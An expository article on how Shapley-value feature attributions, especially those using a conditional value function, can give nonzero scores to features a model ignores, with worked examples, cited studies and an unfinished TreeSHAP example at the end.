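# When Shapley values credit features a model does not use: failures of the dummy axiom in machine learning

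## Shapley values and the two meanings of the dummy property

A Shapley value is one participant's share of a joint result, calculated as the amount that participant adds, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could have joined. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, developed it in the early 1950s for the theory of cooperative games, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain predictions. In machine learning, the participants are the input features of a trained model, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and the joint result is a single prediction. Some researchers use the method as a standard for judging other explanations, and much of the trust in it rests on a few axioms. Some versions of the method give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores, although readers usually take one of these axioms, the dummy axiom, to rule this out. Such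 scores are possible because the axiom constrains the game that an analyst builds from the model, which is a different function from the model itself.

### Dividing a prediction among features

Feature attribution splits one prediction into one number per feature. In an example from van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a bank's model takes an applicant's current debt, number of children and living arrangements and returns the amount the bank will lend. The applicant whose loan is being explained is called the explained input. An attribution method gives each of that applicant's features a score, which should measure how much the feature had to do with the size of the loan. The same feature may account for most of one applicant's loan and almost none of another's.

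*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), points out that most of these methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. A score therefore does not predict what would happen if the applicant earned more. The results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

Shapley's rule works on a cooperative game. Such a game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, with $v(\emptyset)=0$ for the empty subset. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as "an unbiased measure of his expected marginal worth" to a coalition formed at random. As a formula:

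$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ orders of the players, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before player $i$ in $\pi$. The difference in the brackets is player $i$'s marginal contribution, the change in value when $i$ joins.

Suppose for now that someone has decided what each subset of features is worth. A lender's model awards points, and the players are income and debt. Income alone is worth 10 points, low debt alone is worth 20, and the two together are worth 50. If income joins first, it adds 10 and debt then adds 40. If debt joins first, it adds 20 and income then adds 30. Income's Shapley value is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. Debt's is the average of 40 and 20, which is 30. The two values add up to the pair's 50 points.

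With more players, many orders put the same subset ahead of player $i$, and it saves work to collect them. A subset $S$ comes before $i$ in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders: arrange the members of $S$, place $i$, arrange everybody else. Call the share of such orders $p_S=|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$. The Shapley value is then a weighted sum over every subset $S$ that does not contain $i$, with these shares as the weights:

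$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}p_S\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

In a three-player game, the Shapley value gives a player's contribution a weight of 1/3 when the player joins first, 1/6 when the player joins either of the other two alone, and 1/3 when the player joins both. Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Feature Attribution*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, explain why Shapley's rule uses these weights instead of a simple average over the four subsets. Adding players in a random order makes every subset size equally likely, whereas in a large game a simple average would put almost all its weight on subsets of about half the players.

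### The four axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Other ways of sharing out the 50 points are easy to invent. Shapley argued for his by listing properties that a fair rule ought to have:

- Efficiency. The scores of all players add up to $v(N)$, the value of the full set.
- Symmetry. Two players who add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them get the same score.
- Linearity. If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
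- Dummy. A player who adds nothing to any subset scores zero.

As an example of the dummy property, suppose the applicant's postcode joins the lender's game as a third player but doesn't change the value of any subset. It adds 0 in each of the six possible orders, so its average is 0, and income and debt keep their values of 20 and 30.

Shapley's uniqueness theorem states that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms for every game on a given set of players, and that this rule is the formula above. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, and the game-theory lecture notes *The Shapley value* give it in full. The proof uses the fact that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. In a unanimity game, a subset of players is worth 1 if it contains every member of a chosen team, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team never change a subset's worth, so the dummy axiom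 gives them zero. Symmetry and efficiency then require the team members to split the 1 equally. By linearity, a player's value in the original game is the weighted sum of its shares in the unanimity games. The lender's two-player game is 10 times the game whose team is income alone, plus 20 times the game whose team is debt alone, plus 20 times the game whose team is both. Income gets 10 from the first, nothing from the second and half of 20 from the third, for a total of 20, as before.

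Giving an idle player zero does not by itself single out Shapley's rule. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) considers a family of rules that weight marginal contributions in other ways. All of them satisfy linearity, and they satisfy the dummy axiom because any weighted average of zeros is zero, but in general they lose efficiency or symmetry. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that uniqueness holds even if we impose the axioms only on a single game and the games that its subgames generate by addition. An analyst with one model to explain can therefore appeal to uniqueness without considering every conceivable game, but must first define a game for that model.

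Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose 2017 paper introduced the SHAP method and made Shapley values popular for explaining models, used a different list of conditions, consisting of local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Symmetry is not redundant given these three, as they held it was. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and van Batenburg both give counterexamples. Sundararajan and Najmi take a product of three features, all equal to 1 in the explained input, and credit each feature with what it adds in one fixed order. The last feature gets all the credit, whereas Shapley's rule would give each feature a third, yet this fixed-order rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions.

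The terminology also varies. Game theorists often call a player who adds nothing a null player and use "dummy" more broadly. In *The Shapley value*, a dummy is a player who adds exactly $v(\{i\})$, its value when alone, to every subset, and the corresponding axiom gives the player that amount. A null player is the special case with $v(\{i\})=0$. A few machine-learning authors keep the broad sense, as in *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026), a paper on compressing training sets. Most treat the two terms as synonyms. For example, *llmSHAP* (2025), on explaining language models, has an axiom headed "Null player (dummy)". *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) calls the same axiom "missingness", but Lundberg and Lee's missingness, in van Batenburg's rendering, is a different rule, that a feature absent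 from the explained input scores zero. The narrow sense of "dummy", a player who adds nothing, is the one that applies when a model ignores a feature.

### From a model to a game

The lender's game came with a value for every subset of features, but a trained model supplies only the value for the full set. The model $f$ needs a number in every input slot, so it returns $f(x)$ for the complete applicant $x$ but cannot be evaluated for an applicant whose debt is blank. Someone has to decide what a feature's absence means, and that decision determines the other $2^n-1$ values. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) call the result an explanation game and criticize earlier work for concentrating on the axioms and offering little justification for the games.

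One early approach retrained the model on every subset of the features. The three value functions that matter most here leave the trained model alone and fill in the blanks. Write $x_S$ for the known features of the explained input, $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, and $X$ for a random input from the data. The conditional value function is the model's expected output among inputs that share the known values:

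$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

The marginal value function holds the known features fixed and draws the rest from their joint distribution, with no regard to what the known values are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The baseline value function takes the missing values from one chosen reference input $x'$, for example an average applicant:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

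All three value functions equal $f(x)$ for the complete set of features. For the empty set, the first two equal the average prediction and the third equals $f(x')$. A game must by definition have $v(\emptyset)=0$, but subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from every value satisfies this without changing any marginal contribution. The scores add up to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$.

Acharya and de Raaij illustrate the three ways of filling in with a small table of data. The explained input is (3, 8, 2, 5), and the analyst knows the first two features. Two of the five rows in the data set share those known values, (3, 8, 1, 2) and (3, 8, 7, 9), and the other three are (4, 7, 5, 5), (2, 2, 2, 6) and (1, 4, 9, 2). Let the model be the product of the third and fourth features. The value of the known subset then depends on how the other two features are filled in. With a reference input of all nines, the baseline function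 evaluates the model at (3, 8, 9, 9) and gets 81. The marginal function combines the 3 and the 8 with the last two numbers of every row, which gives the products 2, 63, 25, 12 and 18, with an average of 24. The conditional function uses only the two rows that begin with 3 and 8, so it averages 2 and 63 to get 32.5.

Each choice has drawbacks. The conditional function may have no matching data. No row in the table has a 3 in first place and a 2 in third, so the value of that pair of features needs a further estimate, and exact matches are very rare in real data with many continuous features. The marginal and baseline functions always have an input to evaluate, but it may be off-manifold, meaning a combination that the data would not or could not contain, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment. The baseline function also requires someone to choose the reference, and the scores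 depend on that choice.

When the features are statistically independent, the conditional and marginal functions are the same, because the known values carry no information about the rest. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values from the marginal function are the average of the Shapley values from baseline functions whose reference inputs are drawn at random from the data. Sundararajan and Najmi arrive at the same method by averaging baseline Shapley values over random baselines.

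No convention determines which function an author means. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and the marginal one as the alternative, while Sarpong and Commey report that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's paper, uses the marginal version by default. Many authors call the conditional version "observational" and the marginal version "interventional". The label "interventional" can be misleading because some papers on causal Shapley values, whose usage *Null importance* (2026) follows, apply it to the distribution the data would have if someone set a feature to a value in the world. The marginal version only changes the value given to the model.

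### Two dummy properties

Sundararajan and Najmi describe "two functions at work": the model $f$, whose prediction the analyst wants to divide, and the chosen value function $v$, from which the formula computes the scores. The dummy axiom in Shapley's theorem is a condition on $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi, however, define a dummy feature by a condition on $f$, that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Such a feature is an ignored feature. The two conditions yield two properties, so separate names are useful.

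| | Game-level dummy property | Model-level dummy property |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | the value function $v$ | the model $f$ |
| Condition on feature $i$ | $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every subset $S$ without $i$ | $f(x_i;x_{N\setminus i})=f(x'_i;x_{N\setminus i})$ for any two values $x_i$, $x'_i$ and all values of the other features |
| Conclusion | feature $i$ scores zero | feature $i$ scores zero |
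| Holds for | every value function | the baseline and marginal value functions; the conditional one if the features are independent |

Merrick and Taly call the model-level property "Insensitivity". Sarpong and Commey list both properties and call the game-level one "Dummy / Null Player" and the model-level one "Sensitivity-(b)", a name from the literature on neural networks.

With a baseline value function, the game-level dummy property implies the model-level one. Adding an ignored feature $i$ to a subset $S$ replaces the reference value $x'_i$ with the applicant's own value $x_i$, which does not change the model's output. So $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, which makes the feature a dummy in the game and its Shapley value zero. The same argument applies to the marginal value function, which averages such outputs over many reference inputs. Merrick and Taly prove that an ignored feature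 scores zero under any distribution of reference inputs that does not depend on the known values.

That proviso excludes the conditional function. In the example with five rows, the model multiplies the third and fourth features and does not use the first two. When no features are known, the conditional value is the average over all five rows, which is 24. When the first feature is known to be 3, the average covers only the two rows that begin with 3, and the value rises to 32.5. The first feature is therefore not a dummy in this game, even though the model does not use it, and Shapley's axiom does not apply to it. With the marginal function the value stays at 24, and with the baseline function it stays at 81.

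The converse of each property is false. A score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature, or even that the feature contributes nothing to the game, since positive and negative contributions can cancel in the average. *Null importance* makes this point and adds that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function. The choice of baseline can also give a score of zero to a feature the model uses. Sarpong and Commey use the model $x_1x_2$, which depends on both features, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1, because the first has the same value in the baseline as in the input.

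The difference between $v$ and $f$ also affects symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model $x+y$, where the two features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$, and the second is 2 with probability $q$. For the input (2, 2), the scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$. If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.9, the features score 0.5 and 0.1, although swapping them does not change the model's output. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional functions are the same, so switching between them does not change the scores.

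Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, but that claim is weaker. They score each of two models in a game with one player, the single feature that the model uses, and then score the sum of the models in a game with two players. If both features are players in all three games, the conditional scores of the two models add up to the scores of their sum, because an expected value is linear in $f$.

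When researchers write that Shapley values violate the dummy axiom, they mean that the model-level property fails because a feature that never affects the model's output has received a nonzero score. This does not contradict Shapley's theorems. Sundararajan and Najmi state explicitly that their counterexamples do not invalidate the earlier axiomatic results, since every axiom still holds for the value function to which it applies. They object that the axioms have no natural interpretation for a conditional value function, and that users want the axioms to hold for the model.

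## How a feature the model ignores receives a non-zero score

The conditional value function credits a feature with whatever its value reveals about the other features. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not postcode, and people with high incomes tend to live in certain postcodes. Learning an applicant's postcode then changes the income, and therefore the prediction, that an analyst should expect. That change in the expected prediction is the postcode's marginal contribution, and Shapley's formula averages it into the postcode's score. Researchers agree on how such a score arises, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses the conditional function, quotes Jethani and colleagues, who describe the scores as reflecting the information each feature communicates to the model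 rather than the model's "algebraic dependence" on the feature.

### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. Both features are binary, and they are always equal in the data, with half of the inputs at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The game has four subsets of features.

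| Known features | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| second only | $x_2$ | 1/2 |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

When neither feature is known, both functions equal the average output, 1/2. When the first feature is known, both equal its value, because the model returns it unchanged. The two columns differ only when the second feature alone is known. The conditional function then averages over the inputs that share the known value $x_2$. The first feature also equals $x_2$ in all of these inputs, so the average is $x_2$. The marginal function combines $x_2$ with first-feature values from the whole data set, half of which are 0 and half 1, so its average is 1/2.

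There are two orders in which the features can join. If the second feature joins first, it adds $x_2-1/2$ to the conditional value, which is the same as $x_1-1/2$ because the features are equal. If it joins after the first feature, it adds $x_1-x_1=0$. Its conditional Shapley value is the average:

$$\phi_2=\frac{1}{2}\left(x_1-\frac{1}{2}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0=\frac{x_1}{2}-\frac{1}{4}$$

The second feature, which the model ignores, scores 1/4 for the input (1, 1) and −1/4 for the input (0, 0), so it never scores zero. The same calculation gives the first feature the same score, so the two split the total of $x_1-1/2$ equally. With the marginal function, the second feature adds $1/2-1/2=0$ when it is added first and $x_1-x_1=0$ when it is added second, so it scores zero and the first feature gets the whole $x_1-1/2$.

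Shapley's axiom still holds here. Learning the second feature changes the conditional value from 1/2 to $x_2$, so the feature is not a dummy in the game. Janzing and colleagues make this point before arguing for the marginal function on causal grounds.

The example also shows that the problem cannot be fixed by using only inputs found in the data. A second model, $h(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, ignores the first feature but returns the same outputs as $f$ for (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that occur. The conditional value function depends only on those outputs, so it gives both models the same pair of scores. If ignored features had to score zero, the second score would be zero because $f$ ignores the second feature, and the first would be zero because $h$ ignores the first. But the scores must add up to $x_1-1/2$, which is never zero for these inputs. Any method whose scores add up to this total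 and that uses only the outputs for inputs that occur will therefore give a nonzero score to an ignored feature in at least one of the two models.

*Null importance* gives a similar pair of models for two identical, normally distributed features. One model returns $x_2$ and the other returns the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. They agree on all the data, but at the input (2, 0) the first returns 0 and the second returns 1. Marginal scores can differ between such models because the marginal function evaluates them at inputs that never occur, such as (2, 0). In Janzing and colleagues' example, those inputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

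### Two correlated features in a linear model

Most related features are only partly related. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlation between them is $r$. The derivation needs one more assumption, which Rozenfeld leaves unstated, that the conditional means are linear:

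$$E[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=r x_1,\qquad E[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]=r x_2$$

Jointly normal features meet this assumption. To get the conditional values, replace each unknown feature by its conditional mean:

$$\begin{aligned}
v(\emptyset)&=\beta_0\\
v(\{1\})&=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2 r x_1\\
v(\{2\})&=\beta_0+\beta_1 r x_2+\beta_2x_2\\
v(\{1,2\})&=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2
\end{aligned}$$

The first feature adds $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2rx_1$ if it joins first and $\beta_1x_1-\beta_1rx_2$ if it joins second. Averaging these, and doing the same for the second feature, gives Rozenfeld's formula:

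$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1&=\beta_1x_1+\frac{r}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right)\\
\phi_2&=\beta_2x_2+\frac{r}{2}\left(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The terms in $r$ cancel when the two scores are added, so correlation only moves credit from one feature to the other. The marginal scores, $\beta_1x_1$ and $\beta_2x_2$, do not depend on $r$. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that the conditional scores of a linear model also take this form, $\beta_j(x_j-E[X_j])$, when all the features are independent.

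Now let the model ignore the first feature, with $\beta_0=\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=1$, and let the correlation be 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the conditional value is 0 with nothing known, 0.8 with the first feature known, and 1 with the second or both known. The ignored feature adds 0.8 in one order and 0 in the other, for a score of 0.4. The second feature adds 1 in one order and 0.2 in the other, for a score of 0.6. Other inputs give different divisions:

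| Input | Prediction | Conditional scores | Marginal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0 and 0 |

The ignored feature's score, $r\beta_2x_1/2$, depends on that feature's own value and not on the value of the feature the model uses. In the last row, the used feature is at its average and the prediction equals the average prediction, yet both features have nonzero conditional scores. Learning that $x_1=1$ raises the expected prediction to 0.8, and then learning that $x_2=0$ brings it back to 0.

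In the middle row, the two features have equal scores because $x_2$ is exactly the value an analyst would predict from $x_1$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports a similar tie in a linear model with three features. The third feature has a coefficient of zero but a high covariance with the second, and the two have equal conditional scores.

Correlation also shifts credit between features that the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) simulates the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ with normally distributed features, at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the conditional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If only the second and third features are correlated, the formula for two features gives them scores of $2+r/2$ and $3-r/2$, which both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. In the simulation, correlated features also tend to split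 the credit. An ignored feature receives a nonzero score through the same splitting, with its coefficient equal to zero.

*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to linear models with any number of normally distributed features, and states that the conditional means are linear. Each feature's score is then a weighted sum of all the features' deviations from their means, with weights that depend on the model's coefficients and the covariance matrix. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) also illustrates the failure with a normally distributed pair with nonzero covariance, and calls the model-level dummy property "functional null".

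Setting $r=0$ in Rozenfeld's formula gives an ignored feature a score of zero, but this depends on the assumption about conditional means. Suppose $X_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $X_2=X_1^2$. The two features have zero correlation, but $X_1$ determines $X_2$. Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, whose average output is 2/3, and explain the input (1, 1). Learning either feature raises the expected output to 1, and the other feature then adds nothing. Each feature therefore scores 1/6, even though the model ignores $X_1$. Zero correlation does not guarantee that an ignored feature scores zero.

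The same mechanism operates when the game measures how well a set of features predicts an outcome, instead of dividing a single prediction. *Null importance* describes a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ adds nothing, so the best predictor from all three features can ignore $X_1$. But $X_1$ does help when $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both missing, and the Shapley value includes that case in its average. If $X_1$ and the noise terms each have variance 1, the three features together explain 3 units of the outcome's variance, and $X_1$ receives 1/3 of a unit.

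### Rare and unique feature values

The dependence between features can come from a single unusual row in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model $f=y^2$, which ignores $x$, with a small probability $\epsilon$ for the first row:

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f=y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

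The explained input is (5, 5). When $\epsilon$ is small, the average output is close to 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. Only the first row has $x=5$, so learning that $x=5$ identifies the row and raises the expected output to 25. Learning that $y=5$ does the same. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by about 22.5, and the other then leaves it unchanged, so $x$ and $y$ score about 11.25 each. With the marginal function, $x$ scores 0 and $y$ scores about 22.5.

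At a more typical input, the ignored feature's score is almost zero. For the input (1, 1), learning that $x=1$ excludes only the rare row, which lowers the expected output by $22.5\epsilon$. Once $y$ is known, $x$ adds nothing, so its score is half of that change, $-11.25\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, $x$ scores about −0.11 here and about 11.1 at (5, 5). An analyst who checked the scores only at typical inputs could easily miss the problem. People often want explanations for unusual inputs, and Janzing and colleagues note that explaining strong deviations from the average is useful for understanding outliers.

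Sundararajan and Najmi extend this to the case where every value in the explained input is unique in the data. They compute conditional values by exact matching in the training data. As they add each feature, they delete the rows that do not match the explained input on that feature.

If each value in the explained input appears nowhere else in the data, the first step deletes every other row, whichever feature comes first. The first feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and later features get nothing. Each of the $n$ features comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so every feature receives the same score:

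$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-v(\emptyset)}{n}$$

The model affects this score only through its prediction for $x$ and its average prediction. Suppose a lender's model has ten features but uses only income, and it offers an applicant 1,000 dollars more than the average loan. If each of the applicant's ten values is unique in the data, every feature receives a score of 100 dollars, including the nine that the model ignores.

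Scores computed this way are very sensitive to noise, because data points rarely have exactly the same value for a continuous feature. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the features would make all the scores identical.

One remedy is to keep rows that are close to the explained input on each known feature, rather than only exact matches. Sundararajan and Najmi call this smoothing, and count a value as close if it is within a chosen fraction of the feature's standard deviation. Smoothing makes the scores less sensitive to noise, but they then depend on the fraction, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to choose it. Better estimates cannot remove a nonzero score that comes from a real relationship between the features. In the example with two features that are always equal, the conditional values are exact, and the ignored feature still scores 1/4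 or −1/4.

### When an ignored feature is certain to score zero

The marginal and baseline functions always give an ignored feature zero, because replacing its value with another never changes the model's output. With the conditional function, the result depends on the data. Let $i$ be the ignored feature. The model's output then depends only on the other features, so $f(x)=g(x_{-i})$ for some function $g$, where $x_{-i}$ is the input without feature $i$. Take any subset $S$ that does not contain $i$, and let $R$ be the remaining features, those that are neither in $S$ nor equal to $i$. The conditional values with and without feature $i$ are:

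$$\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{cond}}(S\cup\{i\})&=E\left[g(x_S,X_R)\mid X_S=x_S,\;X_i=x_i\right]\\
v_{\text{cond}}(S)&=E\left[g(x_S,X_R)\mid X_S=x_S\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Both averages are of the same quantity, but the first also uses the value $x_i$. The two averages are equal if $X_i$ is independent of all the other features taken together, because learning $x_i$ then leaves the distribution of $X_R$ unchanged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) states this result for all inputs except a set with probability zero. This condition is weaker than independence of all the features, because the other features can depend on one another in any way.

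An ignored feature can receive a non-zero score even if it is independent of every feature the model uses. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent standard normal variables, $X_2=X_1+X_3$, and the model is $f(x)=x_1$. Knowing $x_3$ alone gives no information about the output, but an analyst who also knows $x_2$ can subtract $x_3$ from it to find $x_1$. Take the input (1, 0, −1). With $x_2=0$ known, the expected output is 0, and learning $x_3=-1$ raises it to 1. This happens in one of the six orders in which the three features can be added. The third feature adds nothing in the other five, so it scores 1/6. The second feature, which the model also ignores, scores 1/6 too, and the first scores 2/3.

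The ignored feature must also be independent of the others in the distribution used to compute the conditional values. Even if it is independent of them in the population, it may have a different value in every row of a finite data set. Each value then identifies one row, so the features are strongly dependent within the data set. The equal division of credit under exact matching can therefore occur even when the features are independent in the population.

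Sundararajan and Najmi show that the baseline function is a limiting case of the conditional one. They construct an artificial distribution in which the features are independent, and each takes its value from the explained input with a small probability $\epsilon$ and from the reference input otherwise. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the conditional scores approach the baseline scores. The two methods therefore differ only in the choice of distribution, and conditioning on known values preserves the model-level dummy property when the features in that distribution are independent.

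An analyst can also treat the features as independent by drawing each missing feature separately from its own column of the data. This satisfies the model-level dummy property, since an ignored feature scores zero, but the features the model does use can receive different scores than they do under the marginal function. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the model is $x_1x_2$ and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half of the time. The average output is 0.5 in the real data, but drawing the features separately lowers it to 0.25, because half of the resulting inputs are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which have a product of 0. For the input (1, 1), the scores from the marginal function add up to 0.5, with 0.25 for each feature. Drawing the features separately raises the total to 0.75, with 0.375 for each.

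The property also means that marginal scores take less computation. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* notes that only the features appearing in the model matter in the marginal game. If a model has 20 input features and uses five of them, an exact calculation needs the values of 32 subsets instead of 1,048,576. The conditional game does not allow this shortcut in general, because the 15 ignored features can change the values of subsets and receive credit that would otherwise go to the five the model uses.

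## Trained models and software in which the failure appears

Ignored features also receive nonzero scores in models fitted to real data. The measurements below, published in 2019 and 2020, use linear models, where a zero coefficient guarantees that the model ignores a feature. A related failure occurs in TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, which can produce different scores for two trees that compute the same function. Sampling error can also produce a nonzero score, even when the value function would give exactly zero in a full calculation.

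### Linear models with unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, a data set included in the scikit-learn library. The model predicts how far the disease has progressed a year later from ten features: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. They used Lasso regression, which fits a linear model and sets the coefficients of less useful features to exactly zero. With the library's default settings and three quarters of the data for training, only three features kept a nonzero coefficient: body mass index (399), the fifth serum measurement (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The model explained 35% of the variance in the outcome.

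They then scored the features for 20 explained inputs. The seven ignored features had nonzero conditional scores. Their baseline scores were zero, as expected, because the baseline function always gives an ignored feature a score of zero.

It is hard to tell how much of the credit from conditional Shapley values in Sundararajan and Najmi's study came from real relationships between the features. They matched patients on exact values, so a serum reading that few patients share could receive credit just because it nearly identifies the patient. They also tried smoothing at 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores of the second serum measurement, which the model ignores, changed with the amount of smoothing.

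*True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives a larger example, a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The data come from 25,535 people surveyed between 1999 and 2014 in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The model has four inputs: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is deliberately left out. On test data the model has an AUC of 0.772, meaning that it gives a random person who died a higher risk than a random survivor about 77% of the time.

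The marginal function gives body mass index a score of zero for everyone. When only the four inputs are players, the conditional function gives slightly different scores from the marginal one because the inputs are correlated. Adding body mass index as a fifth player in the conditional calculation gives it credit and makes the other four features relatively less important, even though the model and its predictions do not change.

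The NHANES study estimated the conditional values from the sample means and covariances, assuming that the features are jointly normal. Unlike in the diabetes study, a rare value could not identify a person, because the method did not match individual rows. The credit for body mass index therefore came from its correlation with the model's inputs. The exact size of that credit depends on the normality assumption, which survey data such as income may not satisfy.

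In 2019, Janzing and colleagues ran trials on linear functions with known coefficients $\alpha_j$. They took $\alpha_j(x_j-E[X_j])$ as the correct score for feature $j$ and recorded each method's error. In the first experiment, they generated three normally distributed features with a random covariance matrix, set the first coefficient to zero and drew the other two at random. They ran 1,000 trials, each with a sample of 1,000 inputs. The second experiment had ten features, three of them with coefficients of zero. The correct score for an ignored feature is zero, so its error is its score. Marginal scores had smaller errors than conditional scores, and marginal scores were most precise for the ignored features.

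The third experiment used 10,299 recordings from smartphones that people carried during everyday activities. Each recording has 561 features, which are related because the person's activity affects all of them. In each of 1,000 trials, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three. They estimated the conditional values by giving more weight to recordings closer to the explained input. The conditional scores again deviated from $\alpha_j(x_j-E[X_j])$.

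These experiments cannot show which value function is right, because the standard they use is the marginal Shapley value of a linear function. Marginal scores could differ from that standard only through estimation error, so the experiments measured how far conditional scores differ from marginal ones. The smartphone experiment also provides little evidence about ignored features, because it used fitted coefficients for all three inputs and set none to zero.

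The three studies used tabular data and linear models with three to ten inputs. None measured the effect in a language model, an image classifier or a large model for tabular data. The derivation of the failure does not depend on the type of model, so the conditional function can credit ignored features in those models too. The amount of credit would have to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the linear studies.

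### How path-dependent TreeSHAP works

Each split in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input down one of two branches. The input passes through splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted models combine the predictions of many trees.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced TreeSHAP to calculate Shapley values for such models. They wanted the conditional value function, and they estimated it from the number of training rows that had passed through each part of the tree. To find the value of a subset $S$ of known features, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree and does the following:

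1. If the feature at a split is in $S$, it follows the branch that the explained input would take.
2. If the feature is not in $S$, it follows both branches and weights each one by its share of the training rows that reached the split.
3. At the leaves, it multiplies each prediction by the accumulated weight and adds up the results.

Applying these steps to every subset separately takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and $M$ features. TreeSHAP computes the same scores in time proportional to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the maximum tree depth, by tracking all the subsets together as it goes through each tree. Lundberg and colleagues report that it takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input features. This version is now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, to distinguish it from a later one that uses the marginal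 function.

This constructed example shows how it can credit a feature that does not affect the model's output. The training set has 200 rows and two binary features. Of the 100 rows with $x_1=0$, 20 have $x_2=1$. Of the 100 rows with $x_1=1$, 80 have $x_2=1$. The tree splits first on $x_1$. Both branches then split on $x_2$ and return its value, so the tree computes $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, which does not depend on $x_1$.

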